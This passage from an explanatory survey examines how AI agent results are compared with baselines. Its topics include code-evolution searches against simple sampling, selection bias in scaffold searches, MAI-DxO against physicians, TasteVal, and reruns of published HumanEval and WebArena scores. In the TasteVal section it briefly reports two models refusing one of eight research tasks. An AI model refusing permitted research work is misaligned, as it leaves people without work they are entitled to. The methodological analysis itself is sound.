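| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
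| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of distances | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems, tied on two and lost on five. Conditioned sampling won on four, tied on two and lost on three. Overall, independent sampling was therefore somewhat worse than ShinkaEvolve, and conditioned sampling was about as good.

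Even this is uncertain, because Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. In a separate circle packing test, they ran ShinkaEvolve three times with a prompt that contained little advice, and only one run found its best known packing. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) show how misleading single runs can be in *Evolution or Illusion?*, where they ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks. On one task, planning cheap data transfers between cloud servers, the system with the worst average result from a single run did best when each system kept its best result from 40 runs.

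AlphaEvolve's scores can't be fairly compared with those of the $20 methods, because its budget is unknown and was probably much larger, and it had more mathematical advice. It improved on the previous record for all nine problems, whereas ShinkaEvolve and conditioned sampling each beat those older records on four. One problem concerned the kissing number in 11 dimensions, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. The record before AlphaEvolve was 592, and none of the $20 searches got past 438. The baselines therefore matched an elaborate search at a small budget, but they didn't reproduce most of AlphaEvolve's results.

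Prompts can also create a false gain. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing includes the best known result, advice to put larger circles in the middle, and the name of a suitable optimisation library. With that prompt, ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs instead of one. The same advice made both baselines worse, lowering conditioned sampling's result from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt's writers designed it to prevent ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. Giving every method that prompt would seem fair but could still favour ShinkaEvolve.

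The criticism concerns the claim that the search machinery made the discovery possible, not the validity of the mathematical results. Anyone can check a packing of 26 circles by measuring the distances between them, and it is equally valid whether it came from an elaborate search or a lucky first attempt.

### Changing the problem instead of the search

Gideoni and colleagues got their largest improvement on the uncertainty inequality by changing the problem that the search had to solve. The inequality concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a combination of waves. Let A(f) be the smallest distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. The aim is to find the largest constant C for which

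A(f) × A(f̂) ≥ C

holds for every function that meets certain conditions. Any single function that meets them gives an upper limit on C, so finding a function with a smaller product improves the known bound.

No program can search through all functions, so mathematicians had chosen a family to search within:

f(x) = (α₀H₀ + α₁H₄ + α₂H₈ + α₃H₁₂) × e^(−πx²).

Each H is a polynomial from the standard Hermite sequence, evaluated at √(2π)x. Functions in this family are their own Fourier transforms, and the search only has to choose the α coefficients. The previous best bound was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines each lowered it to 0.3521.

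Gideoni and colleagues then extended the sum from four terms to eight. They also rescaled the polynomials, because the large coefficients of the high-order ones cause numerical errors. With the new formulation, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482 for the same $20. This human-designed reformulation improved the bound by about twenty times as much as the search had within the old formulation.

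This is convincing evidence that the old formulation was the obstacle on this problem, but weaker evidence that search methods are interchangeable in general. The original family has only three free coefficients, so any competent numerical optimiser should find the best choice, and a tie is to be expected. Gideoni and colleagues found more ties when they made other problems artificially small, for example by allowing only circles with a radius of at most 0.1. But in the unrestricted second autocorrelation problem, where a solution can have any number of parts, ShinkaEvolve clearly beat both baselines.

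### Equal tokens and larger budgets

Developers of evolutionary systems often compare them with independent sampling by having both generate the same number of programs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured token use across 600 runs. Evolutionary systems used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per program, while independent sampling used only 4,000 to 6,000 because its prompts don't contain earlier programs. A baseline with the same number of programs therefore uses about a sixth of the tokens.

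At equal tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of system and task. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it won by 23% to 28%. Correcting the sixfold budget gap reduced evolution's average lead only from 9% to 7%. Checking the winning programs made a bigger difference in one case. An evolutionary system had apparently done five times as well as independent sampling at scheduling database transactions, but its best program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. Excluding such programs cut its lead to 2%.

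The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. In Gideoni and colleagues' results, independent sampling also did worst on this problem, but conditioned sampling did best. Building on earlier programs evidently helps here, and choosing those programs at random can be good enough.

Evolution's advantage over independent sampling may grow with the budget. In Oved and colleagues' runs, the last doubling of independent samples improved the best score by less than 4% on every task, while the evolutionary systems were still improving when the comparison ended. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar pattern for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among its users. With 64 programs per run, independent prompting gained little after the first few, while all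 three evolutionary versions kept improving. That study matched the number of programs rather than the number of tokens, so evolution probably had the larger budget.

These results favour feedback, but they don't show that it has to be elaborate. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, kept only the best program found so far. In each round, a model wrote up to 512 edits of that program, and the best edit replaced it if it scored at least as well. They used no islands, archive or novelty rules. The method improved on AlphaEvolve's bound for Erdős' minimum overlap and set a published record for circle packing, though it beat the previous record by less than a hundred-millionth.

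Beck and colleagues' method is simple but uses many model outputs. Its circle packing record took about 7,000, while ShinkaEvolve took 150 to find a packing that is the same to five decimal places, although Beck and colleagues used a small open model. On sums and differences of sets, their method reached only 1.1095, below both of Gideoni and colleagues' baselines. Beck and colleagues criticise those baselines for not consistently beating both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on any kind of task.

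The best evidence at larger budgets comes from *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study by a team that included several of AlphaEvolve's developers. The team used agents to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Their most elaborate agent combined evolutionary search with AlphaProof, a specialised proof-finding system. It solved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem.

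The team then tried a basic agent on those nine, and it solved them all. The agent makes independent attempts, repeatedly editing a proof in each in response to Lean's error messages. It was about twice as cost-efficient as the elaborate agent on most of the nine, but on two of the hardest the elaborate agent was two to five times cheaper. The elaborate agent also did better on those two than a version with AlphaProof but no evolutionary search, so evolution probably helped.

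The choice of problems favoured the elaborate agent, because the team tested the basic agent only on problems the elaborate one had already solved. The basic agent might have solved some of the other 344 problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues call the basic agent's success surprising, because simpler agents had done poorly on competition problems when the team was planning the project. They credit better language models and Lean's feedback, and they expect that the elaborate agent's remaining advantage may shrink as models improve.

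Gideoni and colleagues cite this study as a sign that their findings hold at larger budgets. It supports them on most of the nine problems, but the two exceptions suggest that elaborate search can still be worthwhile on very hard problems, the ones people most want to solve.

### Searching for a scaffold

Developers also use code evolution to design agent scaffolds. A code evolution system writes programs that make several model calls to answer a question, tests them on a set of validation questions, and modifies those that do best. Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to design a scaffold for AIME, an American mathematics competition. In the winning design, three calls with different "expert" instructions each solve the problem, three more criticise the solutions, and a seventh writes the final answer. Lange and colleagues reported that this scaffold beat majority voting.

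Gideoni and colleagues retested this scaffold, along with scaffolds designed by ADAS, an older system, and by independent sampling. All the scaffolds used the small model GPT-4.1-nano and could make up to ten calls per question. The searches used the 30 questions of AIME 2024 for validation, with three attempts at each question. Small validation sets are common because testing one scaffold typically costs $1 to $10. The final test used AIME 2025.

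All three searches chose scaffolds whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points from validation to test. Majority votes over five or ten answers fell by only about 5 points and scored higher on the test than all the designed scaffolds. The 2025 questions may have been harder, but that would have affected the votes too. The extra drop probably comes from selection bias, which arises when a search tries many candidates on a noisy evaluation and reports the winner's score.

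Suppose a search produces 50 scaffolds that are all equally good and would answer 40% of questions correctly in the long run. Each one gets 90 validation questions. If the answers are independent, the standard deviation of a score is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 90) = 5.2 percentage points.

The highest of 50 random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The winning scaffold therefore scores about 52% on the validation questions, then drops back to 40% on new ones. The apparent gain of 12 points is due to chance. With 900 validation questions, the winner would score about 44%.

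The noise in the real experiment was probably smaller, because a model nearly always gets some AIME questions right and others wrong. Gideoni and colleagues calculate that measuring a five-answer vote to within a standard deviation of 0.5 points would take over 60 tries per question. With three tries, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points, so the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would score about 5 points above its true accuracy. Adding the 5 points that the votes also lost gives a drop of about 10 points. By this rough estimate, selection bias could explain most of the difference between the searches and the votes.

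The chosen scaffolds' validation scores fell when Gideoni and colleagues retested the scaffolds with ten tries per question. ShinkaEvolve's scaffold was then no better than the one from independent sampling, with a 49% chance of beating it in a given run.

One remedy is to test every scaffold briefly and then retest the most promising fifth on many more answers. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that this takes half the resources of giving every scaffold the long test. With this procedure and a more robust way of comparing scores, independent sampling found a scaffold that did better than all the earlier ones on the test questions, but only about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, which requires no search.

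### Machine-learning competitions

Gideoni and colleagues also tried both baselines on ten past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction models. They compared the baselines with AIDE, an agent designed for this kind of work that searches through a tree of possible solutions. Every method had 24 hours, one graphics processor and the same language model.

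Conditioned sampling beat AIDE in six competitions and lost in four. Each would have won five medals, but two of AIDE's were bronze, while all of conditioned sampling's were silver or better. Six wins out of ten is not proof that conditioned sampling is better, and some of the margins were tiny, such as 96.23% accuracy against 96.20%. Still, AIDE's more careful choice of what to try next brought no obvious benefit.

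Independent sampling beat AIDE in only two competitions. First attempts almost always crashed on some detail of the data, so both baselines also needed an extra step in which the model repaired its program until it ran. Feedback was therefore essential, as it was for the basic agent in Tsoukalas and colleagues' study.

By contrast, independent sampling did very well on ten optimisation problems from programming contests. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten when every method could write 50 programs. The starting programs probably mattered less than how ShinkaEvolve used its limited attempts. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that it sometimes wastes attempts on small edits or follows one line of development too far.

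### A hill-climber against a tree search

When a study compares whole agents, it is hard to tell whether the search method or some other part of the scaffold made the difference. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) designed *FML-bench* to separate the two. It has 18 machine-learning research tasks, such as making a classifier fairer or protecting the privacy of its training data. In each task, an agent starts with working code for a known method and tries to improve it. All agents use the same code editor and the same system for running experiments, and they differ only in how they decide what to try next.

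Six agents, all using GPT-5.4, each completed three runs of 100 experiments on every task. The simplest, Autoresearch, is a greedy hill-climber. It keeps a change if the validation score improves and otherwise undoes it. The most complex, The AI Scientist v2, searches a tree of ideas in four stages and has a language model keep a journal of the results.

The score for each task is the improvement over the starting code as a fraction of the distance between the worst and best possible results. Raising accuracy from 70% to 80% scores 0.10, and no improvement scores 0. The hill-climber averaged 0.192, The AI Scientist v2 0.193, AIDE 0.178, and OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, 0.151. The other two each averaged 0.132.

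It is doubtful that the top two agents are well above AIDE, though Zou and colleagues describe them as well above the rest. Scores can vary widely between runs. On a continual-learning task, The AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.349 with a spread of 0.339 across its three runs. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, the overall average of each of the top two agents has a standard error of about 0.01. The top two are therefore indistinguishable from each other, and AIDE's deficit of about 0.015 could also be chance.

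The two systems tied on an equal budget of experiments, but the hill-climber used more tokens, averaging 1.74 million per run against 1.43 million for The AI Scientist v2. Under the asymmetrical rule for matched budgets, the result shows no gain per experiment from the tree search but leaves open whether there is one per token. Experiments are a sensible budget for this kind of research because each one can occupy a graphics processor for up to 40 minutes. Zou and colleagues also had to remove the agents' own code editors and some other parts, so the complete agents might rank differently.

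The averages are similar, but scores on individual tasks differ widely. On a privacy task, the hill-climber scored 0.575 and The AI Scientist v2 scored 0.482. On a task about learning from unlabelled images, the hill-climber scored 0.003, compared with 0.113 for The AI Scientist v2. Zou and colleagues think the hill-climber does well when many small changes help, but gets stuck when most changes fail, because it discards any change that doesn't bring an immediate gain.

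Zou and colleagues built a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, to test this idea. It begins as the same hill-climber, but if a set number of experiments in a row bring no improvement, it switches permanently to developing several of its best earlier versions in parallel. It averaged 0.208 on the 18 tasks. When they divided the tasks by how often changes had helped, the original hill-climber ranked first among the seven agents on the tasks with frequent gains and sixth on the others. AdaptiveSearch ranked in the top two on both groups.

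The idea is sensible, but a lead of 0.015 is again within the range of chance. Zou and colleagues also developed AdaptiveSearch after seeing how the other agents had done on these 18 tasks, then tested it on the same 18. New tasks would better test whether adding a second search method to the hill-climber is worthwhile.

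## People and reference solutions as the comparison point

A Kaggle medal compares an agent with the people who entered the same competition. People are the obvious baseline for a claim that an agent can do someone's job, but they are hard to standardise. Unlike a do-nothing program, which gets the same score whoever runs it, physicians may do much better with a textbook than without one. Some benchmarks instead use a person's finished work, such as a software patch. This reference solution is easier to reuse, but an agent that improves on it often gets no extra credit.

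### Choices that decide the human score

Suppose five programmers attempt a task. Three finish it, after one, two and four hours, and the other two give up after eight. The best time is one hour, and the geometric mean of the successful times is two. Over all five programmers, the median time is four hours and the average is 4.6. An agent that needs three hours is slower than people by the first two measures and faster by the last two. None of the four measures shows that 40% of the programmers failed.

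The choice of people matters at least as much. A generalist and a specialist may both be "physicians", but only the specialist would normally handle a rare cancer. Researchers also decide whether participants may search the web, ask a colleague or use an AI assistant, and how long they may work. Pay affects effort too, since a person paid by the hour has no financial reason to hurry, and one paid a flat fee per attempt has little reason to persist with a hard task.

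Reporting rules like those in *STREAM* let readers see these choices, but which choices are right depends on the claim. Barring people from using references makes sense in a study of what they know from memory, but much less sense in a study of whether an AI system would do their job better.

### Physicians without references

Microsoft has compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with physicians under both conditions. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations. Each begins with two or three sentences about a patient. The physician or AI system then asks questions, orders tests and finally commits to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file supplies the answers and test results, and another model grades the diagnosis.

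MAI-DxO, using OpenAI's o3, diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, while the physicians averaged 20%. The paper's abstract presents this as four times the accuracy of generalist physicians.

The 21 physicians practised in the US or UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, and Fortune (2025) reported that they were also barred from using textbooks or consulting coworkers. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible during the study period. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

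The ban on searching was reasonable because the cases are online, where a physician could have found the published answer, and because some search engines add AI-generated summaries. But the ban also removed tools that physicians normally have. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that a generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist. They leave open whether the right comparison is one physician or a whole hospital team.

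The 20% is the physicians' average score. MAI-DxO was about four times as accurate as that, but only about twice as accurate as the best physician, who scored 41%. Using the best score as the baseline would have favored the physicians, because the best of 21 scores is partly luck. Each physician completed about 36 cases. If they all had a 20% chance of diagnosing each case correctly, the standard deviation of a score would be about 6.7 points, and the best of the 21 would score about 33% on average. The 41% suggests that some physicians really were better than others, but the best one would probably score lower on new cases.

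Lenient marking probably doesn't explain the gap. Physicians at Microsoft also marked 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the human ones, and disagreed with the automatic marks on only five. In four of those, the automatic marks were too strict.

### Physicians with references

Microsoft's October 2026 study in *Science* used a stronger baseline. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, physicians scored 36% on the complex cases with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. A newer version of MAI-DxO scored 83%. The study also included more typical cases from emergency departments.

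| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no references | 83% | 22% | 61 points | 3.8 |
| Complex, with references | 83% | 36% | 47 points | 2.3 |
| Emergency department | 80% | 47% | 33 points | 1.7 |

On the complex cases, about three-quarters of the gap in percentage points remained against the stronger baseline. The ratio of the system's score to the physicians' score fell proportionally more, from 3.8 to 2.3, because a ratio is very sensitive to a low baseline. By either measure, the lack of references explains only a small part of the system's lead over generalists. If any physicians found the published cases while searching, their 36% would be too high and the real gap would be larger.

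MAI-DxO may also have benefited from cases its models memorised during training. In the 2025 study, Nori and colleagues kept the 56 newest cases hidden from the system's developers. Most of these were published after the models' training data ended, and the system did about as well on them as on the older cases, which is good evidence against memorisation in that study. The 2026 study again used 304 complex cases, but its best results came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). The newer models' training data could include more of the published cases.

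The emergency cases better match what generalists do, and the physicians did better on them. The system's 33-point lead is still large and would be harder to dismiss as an effect of unusual cases, although simulated patients leave out much of a physician's work.

Even the 2026 baseline was one generalist working alone. Microsoft did not test specialists or teams, who would normally handle the complex cases. The study therefore supports the claim that MAI-DxO diagnoses these written cases more accurately than a generalist with references, but not that it is more accurate than a hospital. A hospital considering the system would also want to know how well its physicians do with an ordinary chatbot, which is much cheaper.

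### What the panel added to the model

A comparison with people can't show whether a scaffold helped, because the model alone might have beaten them. MAI-DxO, for example, is a scaffold in which one language model plays a panel of five physicians. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests, and one checks the panel's work for consistency.

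Nori and colleagues also tested the models with a short prompt and no panel. The costs in this table cover the patient's visits and tests but exclude the cost of running the model, which was about $0.15 per case.

| System | Accuracy | Medical cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, no references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cost limit | 79.9% | $2,396 |
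| MAI-DxO with o3, no cost limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The version without a cost limit beat the physicians by 62 points. The model alone accounts for 58.7 of these, or 95%, and the panel for the other 3.3, which was not statistically significant. This division is approximate because the physicians saw only the 56 newest cases, but the AI systems tended to do slightly better on those cases than on the full set.

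One version ran several independent panels and had a further panel choose the final diagnosis. Its gain of 6.9 points over o3 alone was significant, but repeated sampling could explain some or all of it. A fair test would run o3 alone the same number of times and choose among its answers in the same way.

The panel helped weaker models more. Across models from several companies, it raised accuracy by an average of 11 points, and the gain was significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini. Similarly, in software engineering, elaborate scaffolds seem to matter less as models improve. Reports on the 2026 study are consistent with this pattern. IT之家 wrote that, according to the study's own data, much of the improvement came from the underlying models, and the panel added to it. *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (Yesil, 2026) made the same criticism.

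The panel's clearest benefit with o3 was that it cut the cost of tests, by 40% with no loss of accuracy and by 69% with a cost limit. In one case, o3 alone ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser, confirmed it with a blood test and got the diagnosis right for $795.

But the baseline was weak here too. Its prompt instructed the model to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis and didn't mention cost, while the panel had a member whose job was to save money. Adding a sentence about cost to the plain prompt might have achieved some of the same saving. Until someone tests that, it's unclear how much of the saving requires a panel.

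### The best expert on each task

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets a much more demanding human baseline. It measures one part of AI research, deciding what experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Its eight tasks include selecting training data and making models resist malicious prompts. The human baseline comes from 24 experts who had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

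| | MAI-DxO, 2025 | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21 generalist physicians | 24 researchers in related fields |
| Outside information | None | Internet access |
| AI assistance | None | A coding agent, but no help with experiment design |
| Time | No limit, 11.8 minutes on average | Up to 120 hours |
| Baseline score | Average of all attempts | Best attempt on each task |

Jaffe and Sherburn also paid each expert for 4 to 16 hours of reading about the field before the task began. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each model ran six times per task, but its result is the average of those runs rather than the best one.

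Taking the best attempt can raise a baseline considerably. If experts' results on a task follow a normal distribution, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three is 0.85 above it. The baseline therefore depends on how many people the researchers recruit. In TasteVal, "better than the best expert" means better than the best of a few experts per task, not the best of 24.

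### What the 2.3-fold figure measures

Every participant, human or model, had up to 40 hours of running time on one graphics processor. The compute multiplier compares how much of that time two participants needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5, the highest-scoring of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3 relative to the experts.

An expert's run and a model's run rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the final score of the weaker run. If an expert ends a 40-hour run with a score that the model reached after 20 hours, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model ends a 40-hour run with a score that the expert reached after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The overall figure is the geometric mean across tasks, so multipliers of 4 and 0.25 average to 1.

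A multiplier of 2.3 means Opus 5.5 would typically need about 17 hours of processor time to match what the best expert achieved in 40. It does not mean the model's final results were 2.3 times as good, or that it could work with fewer processors. The model's own thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours, but it was cheap, and a run with Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably ahead of the experts, but by an uncertain amount. The interval for Claude Fable 5.1 includes 1. Both models were evaluated on the same seven tasks because both refused to do the eighth. Jaffe and Sherburn treat the refusals as missing data, and scoring the experts and the other models on only those seven tasks barely changes the result. Treating refusals as missing is reasonable for a measure of ability, but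 someone who needed the eighth task done would count a refusal as a failure.

The trend depends heavily on the measure. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The final score relative to the experts, which ignores how much processor time a run used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. The two results are compatible because progress on a task usually slows down. The last few points of a score can take many hours, so a model with slightly better ideas can save a lot of time without ending much higher.

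### What the fixed coding agent leaves out

The experts and the tested models each described an experiment in general terms. A separate agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, then wrote the code, ran it and reported the results for all of them. This agent had no information about whether a person or a model was giving the instructions.

This makes the comparison of experimental judgement cleaner, since a model can't win just by typing faster. But the 2.3 leaves out programming and debugging, which are a large part of research. The tasks also specify the problem, so the figure doesn't measure the ability to choose a worthwhile one. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback, and a model might do worse in research where a result takes months.

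The arrangement could also be harder on people. Researchers who normally write their own code may notice problems while doing so, but the participants never saw the coding agent's code. Jaffe and Sherburn found no evidence that the division of labour held models back compared with a single agent that does everything. The corresponding test for people would let some experts write their own code, and they might use fewer processor hours or run out of time.

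### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is closer to a hiring decision because agents attempt real freelance projects, and the score is the share of results that judges consider at least as good as a paid professional's work. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

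Human-level performance on this index is below 100%. Suppose a second, equally good professional redid every project. Without ties, judges would prefer the second version half the time, for a score of 50%. If a fifth of the projects were ties, the score would be 60%, because a tie counts as a success. An agent at 41.3% could therefore be closer to a typical professional than it appears. But the score doesn't distinguish slightly worse work from unusable work, which would matter a great deal to a client. Scoring a second group of professionals would give the index a proper human baseline.

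### People as a unit of time

METR's time horizon measures models against people, so it depends on METR's estimates of how long each task takes a skilled person. If those estimates are all double the true times, every model's horizon is doubled too. The growth from one model to the next is unaffected, because the error cancels when one horizon is divided by another. A percentage error that increases with task length would also distort the growth rate.

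In its original 2025 paper on time horizons, METR generally took the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which would be two hours for the five programmers in the earlier example. Ignoring the failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. The choice of people can instead make tasks look longer. On a set of issues from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

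METR answers this objection by saying that its times describe skilled people with little prior context, such as new employees or contractors. That comparison is sensible for an agent that also starts without context. But a model with a four-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in four hours on a familiar project, because the same work might take a newcomer a week.

### When agents pass the reference

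A human reference stops being informative once most good agents exceed it. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, showed this with ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which entrants look for the best solution to an optimisation problem. Ranking models by contest performance separates ALE-Bench's top ten into three tiers, and models in the same tier are too close to tell apart statistically.

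Dong, Zhan and Hu then scored the same runs as pass or fail, counting a run as a pass if it did at least as well as the median human contestant. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten all fell into one tier. Yet 47.8% of all runs had beaten the median human, some by a wide margin. Giving partial credit for results below the median didn't help, because the pass/fail scoring had discarded the differences above it.

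The usual remedy is to use a stronger baseline, such as the winner instead of the median contestant. To test this, Dong, Zhan and Hu divided the models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later.

| Scoring rule | Tiers in top ten, earlier models | Tiers in top ten, later models | Earlier models with zero on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Match the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
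| Graded score with room above the human | 2 | 3 | 0% |

The higher bar separates some of the best new models but gives almost all the older ones zero, so it can't show how far models have come. The graded score avoids this. For a result J, a weak baseline J₀ and a human reference J₁, where higher results are better, it is

s = log(J/J₀) / log(J₁/J₀),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. On ALE-Bench, J₀ is the result of a contestant at the bottom quartile. If that is 1,000 points and the median contestant has 2,000, then a model with 2,000 scores 1, a model with 4,000 scores 2, and a model with 8,000 scores 3. All three would simply pass under the median-human rule.

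The logarithm gives equal credit for equal ratios, so each doubling in this example is worth one point. Without it, a few problems with huge scores would dominate the average. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks would account for 79% of a linear score, compared with 11% of the logarithmic one. The maximum of 3 also limits the influence of problems where the human reference is barely better than the weak baseline, because the formula would otherwise magnify small differences.

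A benchmark's own reference solutions have the same limitation. In one Terminal-Bench task, which asks the agent to speed up a program for choosing investments, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every run. But Claude Opus 5's median program was 10.9 times as fast as the original, while the other two models' programs were 1.3 times as fast, about the same as the reference solution. The test measured the speed but then discarded it. Each model had only three runs, but a gap that large is unlikely to be noise.

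Scoring above the reference is useful only if agents beat it. On METR's tasks, 3.7% of runs beat the human reference, so capping scores at the human level loses little information. On MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle competitions, 10.8% of runs beat the gold-medal reference. Counting medals there separates the top ten into four tiers, while the graded score separates them into only three because extreme results in a few competitions add noise.

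## Rerunning published agent results

An agent's gain over a baseline depends on two scores, and developers often measure each only once. Researchers who rerun published systems frequently get different numbers. Some differences come from mistakes in the original evaluation, and others come from noise that would occur even in a careful one.

### What a rerun can test

Kapoor and colleagues define reproducibility narrowly, as the ability to produce a paper's results from the code and data released with it. Rerunning that code checks the reported number. Rebuilding the method from its description is a harder test, because it also shows whether the result depended on details found only in the original code. Running many agents or models in a common scaffold, as HAL does, checks whether a ranking holds when they all have the same setup.

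A result can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a developer gave the baseline a bad prompt, for example, rerunning the released code will reproduce the baseline's low score and the gain over it.

### The 2024 HumanEval reruns

The agents that Kapoor and colleagues reran on HumanEval in 2024 are now obsolete, but the results still show how published gains can be wrong. The table compares the developers' published scores for LDB, Reflexion and LATS with five reruns of each system.

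| System | Published | Mean of five reruns | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATS, GPT-4 | 94.4% | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5% |
| LATS, GPT-3.5 | 83.8% | 80.4% | 78.7–83.5% |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 91.0% | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9% |
| LDB, debugging Reflexion's programs | 95.1% | 88.9% | 86.6–91.5% |
| LDB, GPT-3.5 | 82.9% | 80.2% | 78.7–82.9% |
| LDB, GPT-4 writing, GPT-3.5 debugging | 89.6% | 91.0% | 89.0–92.1% |
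| One GPT-4 call | 75.0% | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9% |

For four of the six agents, the published score is higher than the best of the five reruns. If the published run were another run of the same system, it would have a one-in-six chance of being the highest of the six runs, so we would expect this for only about one agent. By contrast, the LDB paper reported 75.0% for the baseline, a single GPT-4 call, which is almost 13 points below the baseline's worst rerun.

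The reruns used GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, but the model version doesn't explain the pattern. With the June 2023 version of GPT-4, a single call still averaged 86.5%, while LATS scored 83.5% and Reflexion 80.2%.

An agent score that is too high and a baseline score that is too low add up to a false gain. The LDB paper said that GPT-3.5 had written the programs in its 95.1% result, but they came from a version of Reflexion that used GPT-4, so a GPT-4 call is the right baseline. The published scores put LDB 20.1 points ahead of it. In the reruns it was 0.7 points behind:

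20.1 = −0.7 (difference in the reruns) + 14.6 (baseline too low) + 6.2 (agent too high).

Luck alone can't explain errors of 14.6 and 6.2 points, but it can produce smaller false gains. Suppose an agent and a baseline are equally good, and each one's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run. With one run each, the agent will lead by at least 2 points about one time in six. If the developer runs the agent five times, reports the best score and runs the baseline once, the agent will lead by 1.7 points on average. Reporting the best of several runs introduces the same selection bias that affects automated searches for scaffolds.

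### Missing tasks and wrong marks

Three of HumanEval's 164 problems lack the example tests that these agents need. Reflexion dropped the three problems without reporting it. LATS dropped those three and a fourth that had caused an execution error, while LDB wrote its own tests for the three problems. Leaderboards listed the agents' scores together even though they came from three different versions of the benchmark.

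Dropping three problems raised Reflexion's score by at most 1.7 points, because it would have scored 89.3% instead of 91.0% if it had failed all three. LATS ran some programs against only part of HumanEval's tests, so wrong programs could pass. Kapoor and colleagues found that this grading error raised its score by about 3 points.

They found similar problems on WebArena, where STeP's developers had left out eight of the 812 tasks for unclear reasons. STeP's logs also recorded some failures as successes. In one task, the agent had to post on a Pittsburgh forum to ask where new drivers could practise. The replica of Reddit refused the post because the account had posted too often. The agent correctly reported that it couldn't continue, but the log shows full marks for the task.

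Because of the posting limit, WebArena scores can also depend on the order of the tasks. An agent that attempts several posting tasks in a row will reach the limit and fail, though it might pass the same tasks if they were spread out. The limit affected 30 of the 129 Reddit tasks in STeP's evaluation but only two in the evaluation of WebArena's own baseline agent. However, unfinished login code made the baseline fail silently on some Reddit tasks. Kapoor and colleagues don't say how many, so it is unclear how much this contributed to STeP's lead.

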